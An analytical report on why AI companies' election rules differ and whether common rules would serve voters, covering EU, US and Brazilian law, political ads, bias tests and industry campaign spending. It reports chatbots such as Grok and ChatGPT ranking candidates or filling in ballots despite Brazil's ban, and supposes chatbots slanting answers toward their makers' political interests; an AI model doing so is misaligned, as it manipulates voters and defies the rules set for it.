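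The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose, including risks to elections. These services include Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and X. Anthropic runs no social network, yet its election rules are more developed than those of X and its chatbot, which suggests that the law does not determine how careful companies are.

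A separate regulation on political advertising has had a much more visible effect. Since October 2025, political ads in the EU must carry labels that identify who paid for them. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if those people provided it and explicitly agreed to its use for political ads. They may not profile people by sensitive characteristics such as religion or political opinions. Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU, and both blamed the regulation.

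### Brazil's ban on recommending candidates

Brazil has gone further than the United States or the EU in telling chatbots what they may say. Its Superior Electoral Court runs national elections and writes detailed rules for them. On 2 March 2026, seven months before the presidential vote, the court approved new rules on AI (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*).

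TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), the official text, forbids AI providers to rank, recommend or prioritise candidates or parties, even when a user asks. They also may not express an electoral preference, favour anyone indirectly, or generate sexual images of candidates. Separate provisions cover what people publish:

- Campaigns must label AI content and name the technology they used.
- From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may post new AI-made content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even with a label.
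- A judge may require the person who posted a suspected fake to show how they made it, if proving the manipulation would be too hard for the person complaining.
- Internet companies must draw up plans for complying with the rules.

The blackout tackles fakes that appear on the eve of a vote, when nobody has time to answer them. American disclosure laws leave this problem alone. The blackout also blocks honest uses, such as a candidate's own labelled video in an indigenous language. Justice Dias Toffoli said in TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026) that the court also bans the use of chatbots or bots to boost campaign content, whether or not the content is true. OpenAI's ban on scaled messaging follows the same logic.

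A few weeks after the court approved the ban, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini still ranked candidates when journalists from the news agency AFP asked for the best ones. ChatGPT's "technically" best options included Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor of São Paulo, who had ruled out running. According to the report, published in The Star as *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates. Google replied that Gemini's responses to prompts don't necessarily reflect the company's views.

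The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) asked seven chatbots the same questions before the rule took effect and again about two months later. The figures below, from its *Boca de IA* (2026), are the share of answers that ranked candidates.

| Chatbot | March 2026, before the rule | May 2026, after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
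| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |

The average rose from 66% to 78%, the opposite of what the court wanted, but Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. It refused election questions in March, and Meta replaced its underlying model in April. Without Meta AI, the average fell from about 77% to 74%. Each percentage is based on only about a dozen questions, so ChatGPT's rise could reflect a single additional answer. These results suggest that the rule had no clear effect in its first two months.

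The figures also depend on what counts as ranking. ITS Rio counted any ordering of candidates by any criterion, because no court had yet settled how to interpret the rule. When it asked Claude for the best presidential candidate, Claude declined to recommend one and then described the main candidates, starting with the leader in a recent poll. That may break the rule as written, but it is very different from telling someone how to vote. A chatbot that followed the strictest reading might have to list candidates alphabetically and leave out the polls.

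Weak enforcement probably helps explain why the chatbots still ranged from 36% to 100% in May, even though the ban applies to all of them. The rule sets no specific penalty for a chatbot that ranks candidates. Diogo Rais, a Brazilian election lawyer, told AFP that the court could impose a daily fine, but that the company could challenge the amount.

### Which products changed from country to country

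Google and Meta made the clearest change in response to a national or regional law when they stopped selling political ads in the EU but kept selling them in the United States. Since the same companies made different choices under different laws, the law very probably caused the difference.

Anthropic responded to European law by marking text from its new models for users worldwide, including voters in the United States, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. The company says it has no durable way to limit the mark to people covered by EU law. Mike Masnick, writing on the technology blog Techdirt, doubted this because websites often restrict features by location (Masnick, Beadon and colleagues, 2026, *deepfakes*). He also noted that the code doesn't require marks on text that a model has only translated or corrected.

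Some national differences have little to do with law. OpenAI offers live vote counts in the United States and Brazil, but voting information from Democracy Works only in the United States. The simplest explanation is that Democracy Works collects information about American elections, not that Brazilian law prohibits ChatGPT from listing polling places.

In its June agenda, OpenAI promises to help prevent its systems from "unduly recommending or ranking candidates". The wording resembles that of the Brazilian rule, which was published three months earlier and may have influenced it. But "unduly" could allow some rankings, and Brazil's ban has no such exception.

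### How much the law explains, rule by rule

The law explains almost none of the disagreement over bulk campaign messages. No American law required OpenAI's ban, and the First Amendment would probably prevent such a law. The timing of the companies' decisions doesn't fit the EU's AI Act either, although its high-risk category gives companies a possible reason to ban campaigning. OpenAI was already trying to stop large-scale campaign use in 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act. If the Act had been driving these policies, Anthropic should have kept its ban, but it narrowed the ban in September 2025, when the high-risk duties were less than a year away and the EU had not yet postponed them.

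The EU's limits on targeted political ads might have contributed to Anthropic's ban on using personal profiles to target voters, though Anthropic gave a different reason for it. The ban took effect on 15 September 2025, less than a month before the EU limits. But Anthropic applied the ban worldwide, and the EU limits can't explain why it removed the ban in November 2026, since they were still in place.

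State laws don't explain the rules on candidate images well either. OpenAI ended its blanket refusal to make pictures of real people in March 2025, during a two-year period when, according to MultiState, state legislatures were passing these laws much faster than before. Fear of these laws should have made OpenAI stricter. The final judgments against California and Hawaii came later, so they can't have prompted the change, although a judge had suspended most of California's AB 2839 in October 2024. Midjourney faced the same laws and had a much broader ban.

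Law explains the companies' marking practices better than their other election rules. The Californian and European duties both began in August 2026, and Anthropic started marking its text that month expressly to comply. OpenAI added SynthID to its images and previewed a public checking tool in May, shortly before California began to require both a hidden mark and a detection tool. But OpenAI and Google were already marking images before they had to, so law isn't the only reason for the practice. The laws should make companies more alike on marking, and the remaining differences should mostly follow from what each company's models can produce.

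Google and Meta stopped running political ads in the EU because of European law, but no law explains OpenAI's refusal to run them in the United States.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all connected their chatbots to official voting information in the two months before the 2026 midterms. The election itself explains the timing much better than any statute does, since American law set no deadline that could account for it.

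The law also explains little about why some chatbots recommend a vote and others don't. No American law requires Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini to decline, and Grok has filled in ballots under the same laws. Brazil's ban on such recommendations had no clear effect in its first two months. A July 2025 executive order on political bias gives companies a reason to appear neutral, but it applies to the AI systems that federal agencies buy and sets no rule for what a chatbot may tell a voter.

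## Business interests, reputation and political pressure

The companies' own interests might explain why OpenAI forbids bulk campaign emails and Anthropic allows them, if American law doesn't. A company could write its rules to fit its products, earn money, avoid a scandal or placate politicians. To judge these motives, outsiders have the reasons companies sometimes give, which may be incomplete, and the dates of their decisions, which sometimes fit one motive better than another. Emails or meeting notes from the people who wrote the election rules would be much better evidence, but none seem to be public.

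### What each company sells

For pictures, companies' rules differ largely because their products do. Anthropic has no image generator, so it needs no rule on drawing candidates. Google can offer politicians a tool that searches YouTube for fakes because it owns YouTube.

Differences between products don't explain why the companies' rules on text differ. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, an AI search company, all have chatbots that can write a campaign email. OpenAI prohibits bulk campaign emails, and Perplexity prohibits any use for political campaigns, as Bernard reported. Google and Anthropic permit honest campaign emails. xAI fits this explanation worst. It offers text, images and voice, and its chatbot runs inside a social network, so it should need about as many election rules as Google, but Bernard found no clear policy.

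Whether a company sells political ads explains a little more of the difference. Google and Meta sell them in the United States, and neither forbids campaigns to write them with Gemini or Llama. It would be odd to sell a campaign an ad but forbid it to use the company's own model to write it. OpenAI and Midjourney carry no political ads, and both restrict campaigning. Anthropic fitted this pattern until September 2025, when it lifted its blanket ban even though it sold no ads. The advertising business is a plausible reason for Google and Meta not to ban campaigning, but it doesn't explain why a company without that business would want a ban.

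### Why ChatGPT carries no political ads

OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT in 2026 but refused political ads, which suggests that it cared about more than immediate revenue. American political ad spending for that year's elections was approaching $2 billion by May, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, and even 1% of that would have been about $20 million.

OpenAI said that refusing political ads was consistent with its rules against campaign advocacy at scale, and it promised to do so only for "this cycle". OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated 17 days after the midterms, still lists political ads as "currently disallowed".

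OpenAI's ad ban is much wider than its rule on campaign messages. It covers ads about taxes, immigration enforcement, climate policy and contested social issues, as well as ads that encourage people to vote. Government bodies can't advertise at all, even with public service announcements, so a county election office can't pay to tell ChatGPT users that it has moved a polling place. Such an announcement doesn't advocate for or against anyone, so consistency with the rule on campaign messages can't fully explain the ban.

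Advertisers' worries probably matter too. OpenAI disallows political ads as a sensitive category, along with ads for alcohol, gambling and dating. It also keeps ordinary ads out of conversations about campaigning or political persuasion, which it classes as "brand-unsafe" along with profanity, weapons and disasters. A detergent maker presumably doesn't want its ad to appear under an argument about immigration. If political content drives such advertisers away, refusing it could protect more revenue than it costs. OpenAI gives user trust and brand safety as reasons for its stricter ad categories, but it hasn't published an estimate of the money involved.

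OpenAI may also not be ready to run political ads. Companies that accept them have to check who is paying and follow disclosure rules that vary from state to state. Google and Meta have done this for years. OpenAI expects to accept more kinds of advertisers as its "safeguards, review systems, and compliance infrastructure mature", though it doesn't mention political ads. The next presidential election should help to distinguish these motives. If OpenAI accepts political ads by 2028 and still bans bulk campaign messages, consistency between the two rules was not its main reason for refusing the ads.

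### Complaints from customers

Anthropic gave something close to a commercial reason for narrowing its ban on campaigning in August 2025, saying users had complained that the ban limited legitimate work. The same announcement also helped business customers by specifying that the extra safeguards Anthropic requires for high-risk uses like legal and financial advice, such as human oversight, applied only where consumers would see the output. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the two changes together suggest that it was removing obstacles for paying customers. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) put the company's annualised revenue at the time at $7 billion, up from $1 billion nine months earlier.

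Campaigns can't have contributed much to that growth. If all 39 congressional candidates who reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions had spent $200 a month for a year, the total would have been under $100,000. The old ban on promoting any "issue or position" probably lost Anthropic more business among think tanks, charities and trade associations, which argue about policy every day. The 2025 change therefore makes sense as a business decision. The 2026 change is harder to explain that way, because few customers apart from campaigns and their consultants need to target individual voters. Anthropic hasn't said who, if anyone, asked it to drop that restriction.

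OpenAI's customers made similar complaints, as the 2023 post on its developer forum shows. OpenAI responded differently, by keeping its ban but interpreting it narrowly.

One possible reason is that OpenAI had more to fear from bad publicity, since ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot and often the first that reporters test. The company revised its campaign rules in 2023 and suspended the maker of the Dean Phillips chatbot in 2024, in both cases soon after questions from newspapers.

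Fear of the press would explain why OpenAI wants a clear rule it can point to, but not why the rule covers honest messages. Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* cites a Rainey Center poll in which 62% of voters said "false or misleading content" was their biggest concern about AI in politics. A ban on deception would address that concern without stopping a candidate from emailing her supporters.

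### Size and old scandals

By the time Google and Meta offered AI chatbots, people had argued for years about how search engines and social networks affect elections. In 2020 Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave money to support election infrastructure. Bernard describes the gift as politically neutral, but Donald Trump later threatened Zuckerberg with jail over it. An executive could reasonably conclude that any involvement in elections is dangerous and that it is best to attract little attention.

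The companies' public statements fit this idea fairly well. By June 2026, the relative newcomers OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed midterm plans for their chatbots, while Meta and Microsoft had not. Google didn't discuss political bias on its elections page, although it could have cited Gemini's first place in Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness.

A scandal may also have encouraged Google to extend its restrictions on election questions in 2024, but it can't explain the original ones. Google announced the American restrictions in December 2023. In February 2024, Gemini's image generator caused an outcry by changing the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. A month later, Google extended the restrictions to the rest of the world.

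Other companies have responded to scandals with narrow fixes. After the fake Biden calls, ElevenLabs blocked the voices of American and British politicians but not those of European Union politicians. After Grok gave wrong ballot deadlines, X only added a link to an official site.

A company's size is an even poorer guide to its election rules. ElevenLabs, Mistral, Midjourney and Perplexity have all written explicit rules, though they are much smaller than Google or Meta. Large companies can, however, afford more lawyers and investigators, and they have more users who could be harmed.

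### Pressure from Democrats and Republicans

Companies also had to deal with politicians, who wanted different things. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, wrote to technology companies on 16 March 2026 to ask for more protection against manipulated media. Warner (2026) asked AI developers to do the following, among other things:

- attach content credentials and prominent visible watermarks to media made with their products
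- require firms that build on their tools to do the same
- share their detection methods with social networks and trustworthy news organisations
- set up rapid-response channels through which journalists and civil society groups could check suspicious files
- let victims report impersonation, and look for impersonation themselves

Two months later, OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to its images and previewed a public tool for checking them. California was about to require a hidden mark and a free detection tool, which is almost exactly what OpenAI provided. Warner had instead asked for visible watermarks. He had also asked for a rapid-response channel for journalists and a promise to contact victims of impersonation, neither of which OpenAI's election statement mentions. Given the timing, both the Californian law and Warner's letter may have encouraged OpenAI, but the law explains its choices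 better.

Warner sent the same list to Anthropic, but most of it didn't apply because Anthropic makes no images, video or audio. He also didn't ask anyone to restrict honest campaign messages, so a company could have done everything he asked and still chosen either OpenAI's rule on emails or Anthropic's.

Republican pressure was mostly about bias. President Trump's executive order of 23 July, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and didn't fix the problem, the vendor must pay to remove the system.

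The order is less strict than its title suggests. Companies have latitude in how to comply and can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing a model's standing instructions, specifications or test results. The order doesn't govern what they sell to the public. It also identifies "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a dogma to avoid, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) pointed out that this definition of bias favours the government's own position on a contested issue. A company that follows the order could therefore hardly be neutral by everyone's standards.

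Some Democrats objected. In a press release, *Markey says Trump’s AI Action Plan and Executive Order are “factually baseless”*, Senator Markey's office accuses Republicans of mistaking "fact-based outcomes" for bias against conservatives. Markey cites an answer in which Grok said that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. This is weak evidence, since a chatbot can easily give a false account of its own training.

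In May 2026, Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, jointly wrote to the heads of seven AI companies about bias and wrong voting information. According to MeriTalk, they asked whether the companies had audited their models' answers about federal candidates and would publish the findings before November. Lawler and Gottheimer (2026) also asked for a written promise not to down-rank official campaign and congressional websites. House members face re-election every two years, so they would benefit from that promise. It would also push chatbots towards candidates' own accounts of their records, which is unlikely to reduce bias.

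### Whether the attacks led to the bias tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the autumn after Trump's order. Anthropic was under particular attack by then. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". (Regulatory capture means shaping regulation for a company's own benefit.) 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Sacks escalated the quarrel about a week later, writing that Anthropic's real agenda was to "backdoor Woke AI" through states such as California.

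| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Anthropic begins training Claude to be even-handed, by its own account |
| 23 July 2025 | Trump signs the order on federal purchases |
| 15 August 2025 | Anthropic announces narrower rules on political content |
| 9 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes its bias test |
| 14 October 2025 | Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering |
| 21 October 2025 | Amodei denies that Claude is unusually biased |
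| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic publishes its bias test |
| 11 December 2025 | The White House budget office explains what agencies should ask vendors |

Sacks's attack can't have prompted OpenAI's test, because he made it five days after the test came out and aimed it at a different company. The executive order might have prompted the test, though OpenAI gave users' trust as its reason. OpenAI published the test 11 weeks after the order and called it the result of "a months-long effort", so the work could have begun shortly before or after the order.

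Anthropic's training for political even-handedness has a different history from its publicity about it. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, reported Anthropic's statement that it had trained Claude for even-handedness since early 2024. Fortune corrected an earlier version of the article that got the timeline and motive for the training wrong. The statement is Anthropic's own, but the company's February 2024 post about elections gives it some support, because it already mentioned testing for bias. Trump was still a candidate then, so his order, issued more than a year after the training began, can't have caused it.

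The order and the attacks could still have affected when Anthropic published its scores and how heavily it publicized them. Amodei's statement of October 2025 supports this reading. He cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude less biased than most rivals, and wrote that Anthropic was already making "rapid progress" towards neutrality. He also listed Anthropic's government business, including a $200 million agreement with the Department of War. Three weeks later Anthropic published its test. 404 Media thought that Amodei was trying to calm investors, which is also plausible, because a public fight with the White House can threaten more than a company's federal contracts.

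The budget office issued its guidance four weeks after Anthropic released its test. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies that they could ask vendors for the results of bias tests. Its example was pairs of prompts on political topics, the kind of test Anthropic had just released. Anthropic may have anticipated the guidance, or the budget office may have borrowed a common method. Either way, a published score had become useful for selling to the government. By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) was applying the guidance to its own purchases.

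Other evidence suggests that Anthropic wasn't simply trying to please the administration. Its August 2025 announcement loosened the rules on political content but kept its restrictions on surveillance and other law-enforcement uses, which Roytburg lists among the reasons for the attacks on the company. A company that mainly wanted to end the quarrel would have loosened those restrictions first. By early March 2026, Anthropic had refused demands from the Pentagon, and Trump had announced plans to ban its AI from the federal government, according to Fox News. Federal sales were then a weaker reason to advertise neutrality, yet Anthropic's April election statement still addressed political bias before fake content and voting information.

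Bernard suggested that Anthropic may have chosen that order of topics because it finds bias philosophically important, or because it wanted to counter the impression that it was at odds with the administration. He also thought that counting refusals as bias makes most sense to people who see them as censorship, a common complaint on the right. But OpenAI also counts unjustified refusals, and Sacks's attacks hadn't targeted it.

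Political pressure may also have influenced companies earlier and less visibly. Axios reported that technology companies were adjusting their policies to satisfy Republican complaints before Trump signed the order. If so, comparing the dates of policy changes with the date of the order would miss much of the pressure's effect. The order can't explain why companies' rules on campaign emails differ. It concerns the answers of models that the government buys, and a federal agency has no reason to care whether a candidate may use the same model to write to voters.

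### What Musk wants from Grok

The owner's political aims are much easier to find at xAI. Elon Musk has complained about Grok "parroting legacy media" and criticised it for relying on outlets such as Rolling Stone. In July 2025, xAI changed Grok's standing instructions, telling it to assume that subjective views from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them.

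Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that Grok told a user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that studies what AI can do, attributed the shift to xAI's new instructions, which can change a model's behaviour without retraining. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes. The instructions are consistent with his complaints, but nobody has published a message in which he ordered the changes.

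Four months after the change to Grok's instructions, users in Virginia reported that it was recommending a vote for every Democrat on their ballots. This suggests that Musk's politics don't determine how Grok treats voters, since Grok would then have favoured Republicans. Either the instructions had changed again, or a few sentences about the media weren't enough to overcome what the model had learned in training.

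Grok's behaviour better fits the aim of attracting customers who want straight answers. In late February 2026, Musk promoted Grok 4.20 as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" when asked whether America is on stolen land. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) describes similar comparisons. When users demanded a yes or no on whether Trump was right to attack Iran, Grok answered yes and ChatGPT answered no, while Claude and Gemini called the question too complicated. These examples don't show how the chatbots usually behave, because Musk and other enthusiasts chose them, but they do show what xAI thinks will attract customers. A chatbot marketed for its straight answers is more likely to fill in a ballot when asked, whichever party it picks.

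This aim may be as much commercial as political, since xAI needs to distinguish Grok from larger competitors. It also doesn't explain all of xAI's rules, because Musk could want blunt answers about politics and still forbid users from faking a candidate's confession.

### AI money in the midterms

AI companies and their leaders also spent money on the elections their chatbots were answering questions about. Much of it went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

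The largest network, Leading the Future, wants rapid AI development and lighter regulation. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch it in August 2025. NOTUS reported that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of that year. Perplexity, which forbids campaigns to use its product, helped fund campaigning as one of the network's main donors. OpenAI isn't on NOTUS's list of main donors. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an undated online tracker, puts Brockman's contribution at $25 million. An opinion piece in Common Dreams alleges that Chris Lehane, who helps lead OpenAI's political strategy, was involved in setting up the network.

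On the other side, Public First Action supports AI safeguards and opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws without adequate replacements. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 (WYSU, 2026). By the end of June, the group had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. It works with three super PACs, and Citation Needed, which tracks the industry's political spending, describes one as focused on Democrats and another on Republicans.

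The two networks don't divide neatly along company or party lines. An article on the website of Representative Lieu's office reports that Public First Action has received donations from employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X. In Florida, Leading the Future funded a PAC that backed Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor. Public First also ran ads for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal limits on state AI laws, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). In June, two Democratic operatives founded another group, Guardrails Alliance, to oppose Leading the Future.

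According to the tracker, Meta's own committees spent $1.9 million, mostly or entirely on state races in Texas and Illinois. The tracker lists another $65 million in two committees that were dormant when the figures were compiled.

The most expensive clash was in a Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported that groups favouring AI safety spent $19 million to support Alex Bores, a state legislator who wanted more regulation, and that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Micah Lasher beat Bores but promised to pursue the same regulation, and told the AI companies "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thought such spending is partly a signal to other politicians about what will happen if they regulate AI.

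Calling this a fight between Anthropic and OpenAI simplifies it. Brockman gave his own money, and a spokesman for Public First Action said Anthropic's gift was restricted to educating the public about AI policy. But even with that restriction, if the group can pay for education with Anthropic's $20 million, it can spend more of its other money on elections.

Suppose a Manhattan voter asked ChatGPT and Claude in June whether Bores's ideas on AI were sensible. Both chatbots' makers would have had a conflict of interest, because OpenAI's president was funding the campaign against Bores and Anthropic was funding a group that supported him. Each company would benefit if its chatbot gave a slightly slanted answer, and the voter would be unlikely to notice.

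There is no public evidence that either company did this, but their published tests might not detect it, because they compare left-wing requests with right-wing ones, and Bores and Lasher were both Democrats. OpenAI's election statement and Anthropic's April statement describe general safeguards against bias but don't mention any check on answers about AI regulation or about candidates these groups supported or attacked.

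Researchers could run such a check themselves by asking ChatGPT and Claude the same questions about every candidate in the 35 elections where, by Rogelberg's count, AI groups had spent money by late June. They could then see whether the two chatbots' answers differ in the direction of their makers' interests. They should also include a chatbot from a company that had given nothing, such as Mistral, for comparison. Millions of dollars of attack ads also produce news stories, so even a neutral chatbot that searches the web might repeat criticism of Bores because there was more of it to find.

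The spending doesn't seem to explain the companies' campaign rules. OpenAI forbids everyone to mass-produce campaign messages with ChatGPT or buy political ads there. If it had written its rules to help Leading the Future, it would have let the group do both. Anthropic narrowed its campaigning ban five months before its gift to Public First Action, and the later change, which dropped the ban on voter targeting, took effect only after the midterms. Neither date suggests that Anthropic was trying to help its allies win in November.

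### Differences that remain unexplained

The companies' disagreement over honest bulk messages remains the hardest to explain. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar chatbots, had customers who complained about campaign bans, and faced the same letters from Congress. OpenAI's fame may make it more cautious about the press, but its caution has been uneven. In March 2025 it began allowing realistic pictures of politicians, which are much more likely to cause a scandal than fundraising emails.

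Habit may partly explain the difference. OpenAI has been trying to stop scaled campaigning since 2023, and keeping an old rule takes less effort than defending a new one. But Anthropic had an old rule too, and in June 2024 it was broader than OpenAI's. Fifteen months later Anthropic had replaced it, while still selling a text chatbot to much the same kinds of customer. Either other circumstances changed over those months or the people in charge changed their minds. The changed circumstances could include Anthropic's rapid growth and the new administration in Washington. A change of mind would leave almost no evidence outside the company.

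Anthropic's decision to drop its ban on voter targeting is just as puzzling. The company had called such targeting invasive in 2025, and it gave no new evidence about privacy when it removed the ban. It is unclear whether xAI lacks an election policy because of Musk's views, a shortage of staff or neglect.

Internal documents could settle some of these questions. Lawsuits and congressional investigations sometimes force companies to produce them, and former employees sometimes talk. The most useful documents would be drafts of Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 policies with staff comments, because they would show whether anyone mentioned customers, the White House or voters.

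## Whether common rules would serve the public better

Whether the public would be better off if AI companies had the same election rules depends on what the public needs, not on why the rules differ. Voters need correct information about how to vote and protection from forged statements and scenes. People need to be free to argue about politics, including with a chatbot's help. Campaigns need equal access to the tools, so that a company can't help one party by shutting out another. Everyone needs accountability, meaning that people outside a company can check whether it keeps its promises.

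These interests sometimes conflict, so a common rule could serve one well and damage another. Refusing to generate any picture of a candidate prevents some forgeries but also a lot of satire, and a ban on bulk messages hurts small campaigns more than rich ones.

### The case for common rules

The argument for convergence has three premises:

1. People who want to misuse AI go to the company with the most permissive rules, so one company's strictness achieves little.
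2. Voters can't learn a separate set of rules for every chatbot.
3. Shared signals, such as watermarks, work only if most companies use them.

People blocked by one AI company's rules do sometimes switch to another model. The group behind the Dean Phillips chatbot turned to open-source models when OpenAI's rules got in its way, and a Kenyan marketer whom OpenAI had banned carried on with Claude. But how much a common rule would help depends on how persistent people are. Suppose 100 people want a fake photograph of a burning ballot box. Seventy will try two or three well-known apps and give up, and 30 will keep going until something works. If five of the six popular apps refuse, many of the 70 will find the sixth, so a rule that covered all six would stop them. It would do little about the other 30, who can download an open-weight model.

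Companies can't close that gap by agreeing among themselves, because users can retrain an open-weight model, and its developer may never have joined the agreement. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve*, published in February 2025, warned that the Chinese developer DeepSeek and others were making AI tools more available to adversaries who want to manipulate public debate.

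Developers could instead agree on when to release such models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, argues for releasing them only when there is credible evidence that developers can mitigate the risks. That test is hard to apply to elections, because any model that writes well enough to be useful can write a fake news story. A developer who applied the test strictly would have to keep every useful model closed.

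The premise also supports common rules only against harmful uses. A campaign that switches from ChatGPT to Claude to write honest emails has also moved to a more permissive tool, but this matters only if the emails are bad for voters.

The point about learning many rulebooks is weaker than it sounds, because few voters have any reason to read a usage policy. They need to know whether an answer about a deadline is right. The October audit found large differences in accuracy between products, and a voter could not tell from an answer whether she was using one of the more accurate ones.

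*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, found that chatbots' accuracy on voting procedures was mostly between 92% and 95%, but consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. A common minimum for accuracy in each language would help voters, and companies could still make their own rules about whether a chatbot may write a campaign email.

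The best reason for common rules is that they would let companies share signals, such as the marks that identify AI-generated images. Suppose eight companies make image generators and six run social networks. If each generator uses its own mark, each network must run eight detectors, or 48 in all. With one common format, each network needs only one detector.

Watermarks also need tools that can detect them. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, a nonprofit law and policy institute, in which most chatbots couldn't identify AI-made images, audio or video, even files they had created themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a video is real may therefore get no help from a watermark that the same company added. If companies shared a common format, however, a forger who learned to remove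 it could do so everywhere.

Election officials would benefit from a shared channel for the same reason. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, described a sizable gap in communication between AI companies and election officials, and Bode and Groome noted that no structure sets out how the two should work together. A county clerk who has to move a polling place the night before an election doesn't have time to contact seven chatbot companies. Democracy Works already passes such changes on to its customers, but not every chatbot company is a customer.

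All this supports common rules only if the companies would agree on good ones. A voluntary agreement needs the consent of even the most reluctant company, so it may well be weaker than the rules the more careful companies already have.

### The case for letting companies differ

The most practical argument for letting companies' rules differ is that people can compare the rules and improve them. Answers to voting questions are a good example. In a June 2026 letter published by Verified Voting, 24 civil-society organisations asked that chatbots send people to election offices or a nonpartisan hotline instead of answering questions about when, where and how to vote, or about registration and eligibility.

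This was a reasonable request, given how often chatbots had been wrong. But by the end of October, OpenAI and Google were answering such questions from official data, and Anthropic had announced it would do the same. That is better for a voter who wouldn't have followed the link. If every company had committed to the June proposal, none could have tried the alternative. The companies also reached similar designs without an agreement. Just Security reported in 2024 that Google was working with Democracy Works, and OpenAI and Anthropic later adopted the same supplier's data.

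Outsiders can compare companies' approaches only if they can see the results. ISD was able to compare six models on accuracy, their handling of unverified claims and their choice of sources because anyone can question a chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic have had different rules on bulk messages for over a year, but the public has learned almost nothing about which is better because OpenAI hasn't published figures on how it enforces its ban.

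Companies don't always improve after bad results, either. The Brennan Center tested six image generators in spring 2026 and again in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one company had made real safety improvements.

Another objection to common rules is that a few companies shouldn't decide what political speech people can produce. If OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all banned honest bulk messages, most American campaigns would face a restriction that a legislature almost certainly couldn't impose, and voters couldn't remove the people responsible. Competitors who agree to refuse the same customers might also face antitrust scrutiny.

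Under common rules, an overly broad ban could be harder for users to avoid and for companies to reverse. Other companies didn't copy Anthropic's very broad ban of June 2024, so people whose requests it ruled out could use another chatbot, and Anthropic could later drop it without anyone else's permission.

Supporters of common rules might point out that a single company already makes such decisions for millions of people, but those people can leave. The objection to common rules is also much weaker when the agreement covers something hardly anyone defends, such as telling people the wrong day to vote.

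The remaining argument for divergence is that companies with a common rule would all make the same mistake at once. The companies that rely on Democracy Works already run a version of this risk, but one correction to its records would also reach all of them, whereas somebody has to find each mistake when chatbots err separately. A shared database is therefore a reasonable risk if someone checks it often, but a shared prohibition is riskier because people rarely notice the useful things that a refusal prevented.

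### Whether competition rewards laxity

A good argument for common rules is that companies may compete by becoming less careful. A company can lose a customer when its image generator refuses a request, but it loses nothing directly if the customer uses the picture to deceive someone else. Each company therefore has a reason to refuse slightly fewer requests than its competitors, even if all of them would prefer fewer forgeries.

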